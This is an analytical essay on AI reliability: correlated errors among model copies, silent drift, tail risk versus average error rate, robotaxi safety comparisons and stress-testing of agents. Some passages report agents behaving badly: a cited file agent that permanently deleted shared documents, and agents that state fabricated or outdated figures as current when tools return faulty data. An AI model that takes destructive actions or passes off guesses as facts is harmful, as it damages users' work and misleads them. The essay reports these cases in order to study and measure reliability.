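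Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would do better to abstain. Their argument explains why guessing is common and implies that developers can reduce it. Calibration tests are needed to determine whether a given model's stated confidence deserves trust.

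### Silent drift

A network can also become less accurate while its weights stay the same, because the world changes. Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers.

If a system is right on 99 per cent of domestic invoices and 89 per cent of foreign ones, and a tenth of the invoices are foreign, its overall accuracy is 98 per cent. If the firm expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 40 per cent, accuracy falls to 95 per cent. The system handles each kind of invoice as well as before, but it now receives more of the difficult kind. Anyone who counts foreign invoices could notice the increase.

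A change in the right answers is harder to detect. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 invoices a week into "equipment" and "services". Of these, 300 are for software, which the firm has always filed as equipment. The system is right on 98 per cent of software invoices and 98 per cent of the others. In April a new accounting rule makes software a service.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Software invoices received | 300 | 300 |
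| Other invoices received | 700 | 700 |
| Software filed as equipment | 294 | 294 |
| Software filed correctly | 294 | 6 |
| Other invoices filed correctly | 686 | 686 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 69.2% |

If the rule for filing invoices changes but suppliers keep sending the same kinds of invoice for the same amounts, the system files them as before and its accuracy falls. Its stated confidence stays the same because it depends only on the inputs and the weights. Monitoring the inputs, outputs or confidence therefore would not reveal the fall. Someone has to compare the system's answers with freshly checked ones, or hear about the new rule.

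The system itself may also change, as when a supplier replaces the underlying model or an employee edits the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each task. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a generative model's performance drops, the cause is often unclear. It could be a change in the data or the prompt, a hidden breach of some constraint, or a kind of failure that never appeared in training. After the CrowdStrike crash, by contrast, a memory record showed which instruction had failed.

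### Cliffs and wording

Most calculations inside a network are continuous, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the scores. But a system that acts has to choose one option, and when the scores are close, a tiny change can reverse its choice. For example, it might pay an invoice because "pay" scored 50.1 and "hold" scored 49.9. In a language model, each word of the answer becomes part of the input for the next, so changing one early word can alter the rest of the answer.

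Wording alone can cause such reversals, as Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) show in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Each simulated player followed one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour meant "play the newest card it touches" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards", while convention B swapped these meanings. Language models read a record of the first two rounds and stated which convention each player used.

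About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the record contained no evidence about them. For these players, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "A" 89 per cent of the time. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions under the two labels, the models mostly kept answering "A", which now meant the opposite. In a group of players who all followed the convention first labelled A, a model that always answered "A" would be right about every player before the swap and wrong about every player after it.

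Opus 5.5 showed this habit less strongly, at 69 per cent, at maximum reasoning effort. The habit appeared only where the record gave no evidence, and a system that could decline to answer would avoid the problem. In 30 further test settings, teams never did worse by declining to act on the models' guesses about these players.

Earlier models were sensitive to how a prompt was written, even when it contained all the information they needed. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing and punctuation in the prompts for one open model, and its accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points. Abrupt failures like these are harder to locate than those in conventional software, because a programmer can read a rule about leap years, but no line of code shows where a comma will change a network's answer.

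### Why copies fail together

Comparing the work of several copies of a model is an unreliable way to catch such errors, because the copies have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in what they learned. Their answers to one question can differ because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, but this randomness does not give one copy any knowledge that another lacks.

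How much extra copies of a model help depends on whether they fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. The first has an independent 10 per cent chance of error on every question, so three copies are all wrong 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The second is always wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions and always right on the rest, so three copies are all wrong 10 per cent of the time. Comparing the answers of two copies therefore reveals most of the first model's errors but none of the second's.

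In the Hanabi experiment, the more accurate models resembled the second case more closely. For players who had received a hint, Beaumaster and Schrater compared the error rate of single copies with the rate at which three copies were all wrong:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

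Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three others did too 78 per cent of the time. At maximum effort, it used 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate about these players, and three copies were still equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers.

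Using different models helps somewhat. A team of different Claude models was less accurate on average than copies of Opus 5.5, yet its three observers were all wrong at once less often, 7.5 per cent of the time against 9 per cent. But different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. For a second set of 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models agreed on their errors more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate.

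A majority vote among models is less accurate when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

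Averaging numerical guesses has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, so averaging many of them would remove the scatter. But the averages themselves were wrong, and different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between their errors was about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

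Engineers have long had separate teams write the same program, then taken a majority vote of the outputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this with 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

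The errors overlap partly because some questions are hard for everyone. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by separate human teams also fail on the same inputs. Beaumaster and Schrater studied people judging the emotion in video clips and people forecasting world events. In both groups, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In the Hanabi experiment, the difficulty of each case accounted for most of the overlap between copies. But the three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy together would predict. This excess was smaller or absent in the weaker models.

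Shared errors are worst when one copy is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as with two payment checkers that have the same flaw. But they reduce failures when a job needs two correct answers. If each answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independent errors spoil 36 per cent of jobs, while errors that always occur together spoil 20 per cent.

Shared errors matter when many organisations use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but any whom the models misjudged had no other firm to apply to.

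### Software, networks and people compared

Brittleness, silent drift and confident error occur in every kind of system, although people often describe conventional software as brittle and neural networks as prone to the other two.

Software is usually expected to fail abruptly, as it did at CrowdStrike, but Knight Capital's quoting programs failed silently when they used test data. Neural networks can also fail abruptly. McCloskey and Cohen found that when they taught a network a second set of sums, it quickly lost the first. Air traffic controllers describe something similar when several problems arrive at once.

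Silent drift can also affect hand-written programs. One that filed software as equipment would have lost as much accuracy in April as the network did, but it would have been easier to repair. A programmer could change the one rule for software and be fairly sure that the other 700 invoices would be filed as before. Drift in a network can sometimes be noticed easily too. For example, a simple count would show a rise in foreign invoices.

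Confident error also occurs outside neural networks. Most conventional programs state no confidence at all, and users may take a neatly printed wrong total as certain. A pilot who has misunderstood a fault can be calm and sure. Developers can train a network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or reward it for abstaining.

| | Conventional software | Neural networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
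| **Onset** | Often sudden, when an input triggers a faulty rule; smooth over much of the normal range | Gradual under random damage; can be sudden after retraining or a change of wording | Gradual if demand rises slowly; can be sudden when problems combine |
| **Visibility** | Obvious where programmers wrote checks; otherwise often silent | Often low, because wrong outputs look like right ones and confidence can stay high | Colleagues can often see strain, but a mistaken belief may show no signs |
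| **Severity** | Can grow at machine speed unless something limits the program's actions | The same, and plausible errors may go uncorrected for longer | People act more slowly, but one mistake can still be catastrophic |
| **Recovery** | Engineers can often trace the fault and send a fix to every copy | The earlier weights are easy to restore; the cause is often unclear, and retraining can harm other skills | Rest, help or a lighter load often works; a wrong belief may need someone else to correct it |
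| **Dependence** | Identical copies share every bug; separately written versions share some failures | Copies share most of their persistent errors; different models share many | People err together on hard cases, and two can lose attention at once |

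## Whether the shape of failure should count as well as its rate

Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI agents, A and B, that use tools such as a payments program to carry out tasks. Each makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks. When an agent flags a task as doubtful, a clerk reviews it for $10 and corrects any mistake. An error that nobody catches usually costs $500, but one of Agent B's errors sends a large payment to the wrong company and costs $50,000.

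| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, at $10 each | 18 ($180) | 2 ($20) |
| Ordinary errors missed, at $500 each | 2 ($1,000) | 17 ($8,500) |
| Severe errors missed, at $50,000 each | 0 | 1 ($50,000) |
| **Total loss** | **$1,180** | **$58,520** |

Both agents are right 98 per cent of the time, but B loses about 50 times as much as A. Even if A also flagged all 980 tasks that it got right, the extra reviews would raise its total to only $10,980, which is still less than B's.

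*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of two agents that manage files, each with 80 per cent accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, which takes someone a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

### The reply from expected loss

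A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that anyone needs the idea of a failure profile, because decision theory already has expected loss, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost and adds up the results. Agent A's expected loss is $1.18 per task and Agent B's is $58.52, so anyone who calculates it will choose A. On this view, the example shows only that we shouldn't count errors as if they all cost the same.

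The sceptic is largely right. The calculation includes severity and visibility through the cost of each error, which is $10 if the agent flags it and $500 or more if it does not. It could also include the rest of the failure profile if the evaluator knew the probability and cost of every possible pattern of failure. Evaluators rarely know this and are more likely to multiply a measured error rate by a typical cost per error, which can give a badly wrong estimate.

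Judging a system by its error rate alone assumes that 20 errors cost 20 times as much as one. Suppose a small accounts team can easily fix one wrong payment a day, but a backlog delays other work and angers suppliers, so the daily cost is $100 times the square of the number of errors. One error a day for 20 days then costs $2,000, while 20 errors on one day cost $40,000, even though the error rate is the same. Copies of one model are prone to clustered errors because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

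A fleet of self-driving cars that runs the same software can learn from every car's experience. But one bad update can also affect every car, as the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). An overloaded phone network, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, can also affect the whole fleet. A forecast that treats crashes as independent would miss the clusters of crashes that such events can cause.

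The harm an error does also depends on how soon someone can respond. If an alarm had led Knight Capital's staff to stop the router after five minutes, the same fault would have cost about $50 million instead of $460 million. Because most of the loss came from the delay, a failure like that can't be assigned a fixed cost per error.

### Unknown conditions and rare errors

An average error rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose one agent errs on 2 per cent of tasks in all conditions, and another errs on 1 per cent normally but 51 per cent when a supplier database is down. If the database is down for 2 per cent of the test tasks, both agents score 98 per cent. If it is down for 10 per cent of tasks in real use, the second agent's error rate rises to 6 per cent. A buyer who does not know how often the database will fail cannot tell from the average which agent is better,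 but can see from the separate figures how often each will err when it does. This is why Dai and colleagues call expected performance a weak guide in high-stakes work, where a few unlikely conditions may cause most of the harm.

The conditions of a test can include the people who supervise it. Woods argues again in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that people cover for a system's shortfalls. If so, an error rate that a firm measured while clerks were correcting an agent's instructions and chasing missing documents may understate how often the agent would err when working alone.

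A test may also miss rare errors entirely. Suppose Agent B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 error on each task. A test of 1,000 tasks then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such error, in which case B's measured loss would be about $8,500, a seventh of its true expected loss. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without an event, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 tasks without a severe error, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which at $50,000 per error is an expected loss of $150 per task.

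So expected loss may depend mostly on the number the evaluator knows least about. Limiting the damage is often easier than estimating how often it will happen. If the firm blocked Agent B's payments above $1,000, and no error could cost more than the payment itself, the firm's loss in the example would fall to at most $9,520. The firm could rely on that limit without knowing how often B makes severe errors.

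### Ruin and the tail

Even a correct expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones, and the difference can matter. Agent C loses $1,000 every month. Agent D has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected loss of $1,000 a month. A firm with $50,000 in reserve that can pay $1,000 a month out of its income could use Agent C indefinitely. With Agent D, it would have a 45 per cent chance of going bankrupt within five years (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

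Across thousands of firms, agents C and D would cost the same in total, but a bankrupt firm gains nothing from other firms' good months. The sceptic can fairly reply that the sum should include the cost of bankruptcy. In that case, the cost of an error depends on who bears it, so a large bank could treat the two agents as equivalent even though this firm could not.

Risk managers use tail measures, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), to describe the worst outcomes separately from the average. At the 95 per cent level, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. For Agent C this is $1,000, because it loses that amount every month. For Agent D, the worst five months in a typical 100 consist of one loss of $100,000 and four months with no loss, so its CVaR is $20,000, which is 20 times Agent C's even though the two agents have the same expected loss.

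To use CVaR, someone has to choose a level, and that choice affects how good D looks. CVaR also requires data on rare losses, which a short test does not provide.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. Yet their separate safety score is also an average. It multiplies the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the mean severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1 per cent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation on 4 per cent. A firm that wanted to rule out the first agent would need a separate limit on high-severity violations.

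### When the average rate is enough

For many jobs, the shape of failure matters little. Suppose a system sorts 100,000 e-mails into folders and misfiles 2 per cent of them. The errors are independent, the recipient soon notices each one, and moving the message costs $1 of someone's time. The expected loss is $2,000, and the actual loss will be within $90 of that about 95 per cent of the time, so the firm would learn almost nothing new from a tail measure.

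The calculation works because the errors are small, independent, reversible and quickly seen. If one of those conditions fails, the average becomes less informative. For example, if a spam filter hides an e-mail that contains a court deadline, the error is serious, hard to see, and irreversible once the date has passed.

Some features of a good failure profile can be undesirable. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency, or getting the same result on repeated attempts, as part of reliability. But a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is not very useful. When a person chooses among suggestions and discards the bad ones, variety may be worth a higher error rate.

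### The cost of waiting

Demanding a better failure profile can also do harm, because the people or machines that do the work in the meantime make errors too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States:

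| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saves more lives mainly because people take decades to replace their cars, and a delay postpones that replacement. In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves modelled, early introduction saved more lives in the long run.

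The result assumes that the cars are safer than people from the start and keep improving, and both assumptions were hard to check in 2017. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, told Medical Xpress (2017) that the analysis was "deeply speculative", partly because experts had not agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a short delay would. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

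Much better evidence now comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, which compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the taxis had, per mile, 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 per cent. Waymo calculates a similar reduction, 82 per cent, from its own 270 million driverless miles, and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance. The Governors Highway Safety Association has also changed its tone. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people had expected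 self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

This is a strong case for letting such cars drive where they have proved safe. It is weaker evidence that the average is all that matters, because Waymo's cars fail in less serious ways as well as less often. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a single vehicle, and quotes an IIHS comment that the cars get into "less egregious types of crashes". With Waymo, nobody has had to decide whether to allow a system that crashes less often but in worse ways.

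The overall figure also averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, though the sample was small. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the figures do not show how the cars would perform on an icy country lane.

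### Which human, and whose risk

Koopman and Widen, replying to Kalra and Groves, agree that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver but deny that this is enough. One reason is that the human average is hard to define. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A new car that drives through empty streets in fair weather could easily beat an average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers, even if it drove no better than a sober person would in its place.

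Regulators have partly addressed this. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that the United Nations and European Union rules it examines both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rule ties the comparison to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

A good average can also come from something other than the learned system. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of computer-driven cars with 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking. The fleet beats the human average, even though the same cars would be safer with people driving them. Crediting an office agent with an improvement that came from a new payment limit would be the same mistake.

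Koopman and Widen also object that a total leaves out who gets hurt. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the example of a world in which self-driving cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit by speeding cars on marked crossings near schools. Koopman predicts that the public would not accept this.

That is surely right as a prediction, but it is less convincing as an argument against the cars, because banning them would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. If every death happened near a school, the operator could instead keep the cars out of school zones until it had fixed the fault, and so prevent most of the 10,000 deaths as well. Someone who looked only at the total would not see that option. Dai and colleagues mention a milder real case, a Waymo recall in December 2025 over software that could make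 its cars drive past stopped school buses. The sensible response to such a fault is to correct or restrict that one behaviour, whatever the cars' average safety record.

Koopman proposes replacing the single number with a set of minimum standards. They include beating comparable human drivers, adding no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obeying the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. The standards don't require perfection, but a vehicle must meet all of them, so a company can't offset pedestrian deaths with gains in passenger safety. However, every added standard can delay a system that would save lives, which is the loss that Kalra and Groves measured. A strict minimum makes most sense for severe harms. For a minor fault, such as stopping too long at junctions, it would be better to weigh the nuisance against the lives lost by delaying the system.

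### Whether greater capability makes the question redundant

Another objection is that better models will solve the problem even if nobody works on the shape of failure. A system that never errs is consistent, and it would be right to state 100 per cent confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that the models they tested were far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder tasks as models improve.

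They add that two models with the same accuracy can need different treatment. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its operator can send those tasks to a person and let the model do the rest, which isn't possible when the failures fall on different tasks each time. Consistent failures make extra copies of a model a poor check on its work, but they have this advantage as long as someone can recognise the difficult tasks beforehand.

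Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, that how an agent fails might stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy. However, they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

The invoice example gives a similar figure. Agent B's errors cost $2,926 each on average. If it made fewer errors in the same proportions, its expected loss would match Agent A's at 99.96 per cent accuracy. Above that, B would be the better choice, even though it rarely flags its mistakes. So the objection is correct for losses that the firm can absorb, and it becomes stronger as accuracy rises.

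A low error rate is not enough when a single error could be ruinous. An agent with 99.999 per cent accuracy that does a million tasks a year makes about ten errors. If one in 20 is severe, as with Agent B, the firm should expect a severe error every two years. Greater accuracy postpones that loss but does not reduce it. Very high accuracy is also hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would need about 300,000 consecutive error-free tasks to support a claim of 99.999 per cent, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test.

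### Stopping instead of continuing

A system can degrade gracefully by stopping, which is often safer than continuing to run while damaged. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments an hour and loses access to its supplier records. If it carries on, 5 per cent of its payments go wrong at $500 each, a loss of $2,500 an hour. It should halt instead, because late payments cost $10 each, or $1,000 an hour.

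A narrower service might do better than either. If the agent can still make 20 payments an hour to suppliers it paid last week, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it loses $50 an hour through errors and $800 through the 80 late payments. That is $150 an hour less than it would lose by halting. Partial service loses less only because the designers found a part of the job that the fault barely affects.

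It also assumes that someone knows the error rates, but nobody may know them during a fault. The firm can still predict the cost of halting, such as late fees, while a payment agent with an undiagnosed fault could do almost anything within its permissions. Halting also means that staff don't have to repair a live system, as they tried to do at Knight Capital, where the attempt made matters worse.

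A halt can also harm people outside the firm. Koopman gives the example of robotaxis that block emergency vehicles by stopping in a traffic lane to protect themselves and their passengers, or that block junctions during a power cut. The harm grows faster than the number of cars, because other drivers can steer around one stopped car, but a hundred stopping at the same moment can close a district. A car that can still steer should usually leave the junction before it halts.

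### Reversibility and supervision

How much the shape of failure matters therefore depends on what happens after an error. Agents A and B show this if the firm changes its arrangements and the agents stay the same:

| Arrangement | Loss with Agent A | Loss with Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reviews all 1,000 tasks at $10 each and catches every error | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No one reviews tasks first, but someone soon notices every error and can undo it for $10 | $200 | $200 |
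| A clerk reviews only the flagged tasks, and no one can undo the errors that get through | $1,180 | $58,520 |

With full review or cheap, prompt correction, the two agents cost the same, and the firm needs to know only the error rate. Their costs differ only when the firm removes both protections. Because the agents fail in different ways, full review costs more than it saves with Agent A but saves $48,520 with Agent B, as the table shows. The firm therefore has good reason to let A work alone and to keep checking B.

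Reviewers miss things and corrections are seldom complete, so most jobs fall between these cases. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction between agents that assist a person and agents whose output takes effect directly. They give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. Dai and colleagues also hold that a system needs stricter control of its worst outcomes as it gains autonomy.

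The arguments support giving the shape of failure more weight as a system's actions become harder to reverse and as fewer people check them before they take effect. If a clerk approves each payment an agent drafts, the firm can judge the agent mainly by how often it is right. Before letting the same agent send payments overnight without approval, the firm also needs to know which errors the agent would flag, how large the unflagged ones could be, and how many could happen before morning.

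## Testing how performance falls under stress

A firm can test how well an agent performs under bad conditions by creating those conditions and measuring the results. Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models tasks from banking, consulting and law, then repeated them with some information missing, wrong or padded with irrelevant material. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original tasks. On the altered ones, Hunyuan's score fell by 15.5 per cent and Qwen's by 43.1 per cent.

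That comparison gives two points per model, one without stress and one with it. To tell a gentle decline from a cliff, a tester needs more of the degradation curve:

1. State the operating conditions.
2. Choose the stresses.
3. Test each stress at several strengths.
4. Repeat the runs, and include runs with no stress.
5. Plot the results with their margins of error.
6. Test more strengths near any sharp drop.
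7. Combine the stresses.

### Choosing the stresses

Suppose the firm wants to test an agent that pays invoices. Its operating conditions might be typed or scanned invoices in English, from suppliers in the firm's database, with no more than 15 per cent of look-ups in that database failing. The tester should write these limits down before the test. A sharp drop inside them is a reason to refuse approval, while a drop beyond them shows how much margin the agent has. The strengths therefore have to run past the limits:

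| Stress | What the tester varies | Five strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Share of characters on a scan that are unreadable | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16% |
| Tool faults | Share of supplier look-ups that fail | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25% |
| Changed formats | Number of database fields with new names | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Rewording | How far the instruction departs from the original | Synonyms; then also a new order; irrelevant details; abbreviations; typing errors |

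Task length is a further stress, which needs a method of its own.

Rewording has no natural unit, a problem Sawada and Kasahara (2026) met in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* when they tested programs that control a simulated robot arm. They could double the size of a camera shift or a lighting change from one strength to the next, but they could make a rewording stronger only by adding further kinds of change. The steepness of a curve for rewording therefore means little, because the strengths along its horizontal axis have an order but no real distances between them.

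Records of past incidents are a good source of stresses to test. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 57,240 online discussions about tools that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Nearly 14,000 described a failure clearly enough to classify. Of these, 71 per cent involved an explicit error message, 19 per cent involved wrong or malformed data with no error message, and 10 per cent involved a delay or a tool that never responded. In 91 per cent of cases, the fault lasted until somebody fixed it. People are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones, so these figures are less representative of everyday operation than of complaints.

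A test that includes only explicit errors would miss the faults that agents handle worst. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents tended to report that data was unavailable when a tool returned nothing. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, they stated a specific wrong answer in 38.3 per cent of runs. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a request for India's current population for which the tool returned 2011 census figures. Three of five agents presented the old figure as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure. For each run, the tester should therefore record whether the agent succeeded, reported that it could not finish, or gave a wrong answer as if it were right.

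Changed conventions also reduce performance more than noise does. In *StressWeb* (2026), the success rate of web-browsing agents fell from 54.3 per cent under normal conditions to 49.8 per cent with visual noise, but it fell most when websites stopped following the usual rules of interaction.

A fair test must leave the agent a correct way to respond. If the tester deletes the amount from an invoice, no agent can pay it correctly without more information, so the right response is to stop and ask. Xu and colleagues counted such tasks as successes only if the agent asked for the missing information, received it and then reached the right answer. They also used a second model to check that every altered task could still be solved.

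The timing of a stress can matter as much as its strength. In the robot tests of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the program LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time when an object's destination changed before the task began, but only 29.2 per cent when it changed during the task. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3 per cent success when they came before the task and 60.8 per cent when they came during it. Testing an invoice system with the database already down may therefore be a poor predictor of how the system behaves when the database fails halfway through a payment.

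### Baselines, repeats and margins of error

Agents often do the same task differently from run to run, so a tester has to know how much results vary without stress. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. When a tool was missing, 39.9 per cent of runs reached the state of a fault-free run. The missing tool therefore accounted for a loss of about 23 percentage points, not the 60 that a tester would calculate from an assumed baseline of 100 per cent.

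Repeating a task shows how much one agent's results vary on it, but it does not replace testing more tasks. Running 20 invoices five times each gives less information about invoices in general than running 100 invoices once each, because a confusing layout may cause all five runs of an invoice to fail. To account for this in their margins of error, Sawada and Kasahara repeatedly drew random samples of tasks, keeping each task's results together, and measured how much the success rate varied between samples.

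The number of tasks also limits how small a drop the tester can detect. If an agent succeeds on 93 of 100 tasks at one strength and 60 of 100 at the next, the 95 per cent intervals are about 86 to 97 and 50 to 69, so the drop is almost certainly real. If it succeeds on 72 and then 65, the intervals are about 63 to 80 and 55 to 74, and the drop could be due to chance. With separate sets of tasks, the tester would need about 690 at each strength to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size. Using the same tasks at both strengths usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

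Average success rates also may not show that a system has become slower or more expensive to run. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Hunyuan-3-High used 73 per cent more text per successful run under stress, although the median barely changed, because a few runs became extremely long. A firm that pays by the amount of text, or needs results by a deadline, should plot those runs too.

### Two agents with the same average

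Suppose the firm tests two invoice agents, P and Q, while more and more supplier look-ups fail. Their success rates are:

| Look-ups that fail | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent P** | 95% | 94% | 93% | 60% | 20% | 72.4% |
| **Agent Q** | 88% | 80% | 72% | 65% | 57% | 72.4% |

The averages are identical, and both agents drop below 70 per cent between the third strength and the fourth. But P loses 33 percentage points in that step, just beyond the approved limit of 15 per cent, while Q declines gradually and loses only 7.

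*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes plotting an agent's success against the number of repeated runs, the strength of rewording and the rate of faults, and calculating three measures from the surface. The volume under the surface works like an average, so it would not separate P from Q. The critical threshold, where success drops below an acceptable level, would barely separate them if that level were 70 per cent. The gradient, or steepness of the decline, would separate them clearly.

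Steepness alone would be a bad reason to choose Q, however. Suppose the firm's records show that it does 50 per cent of its tasks at the first strength, 30 per cent at the second, 15 per cent at the third, 4 per cent at the fourth and 1 per cent at the fifth. The expected success rates are then:

P: 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 94 + 0.15 × 93 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 92%

Q: 0.5 × 88 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.15 × 72 + 0.04 × 65 + 0.01 × 57 ≈ 82%

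Choosing Q for its gentler slope would give the firm about ten more failures per 100 tasks, but P's lead depends on the weights. If tasks came only at the first and fifth strengths, Q would fail less often overall once more than about 16 per cent were at the fifth. Bad conditions also tend to arrive together. If all the tasks at the fifth strength fall on one day, and there are 1,000 of them, P fails on 800 and Q on 430. An accounts team that can repair 500 invoices a day could fix all of Q's failures that day but not all of P's.

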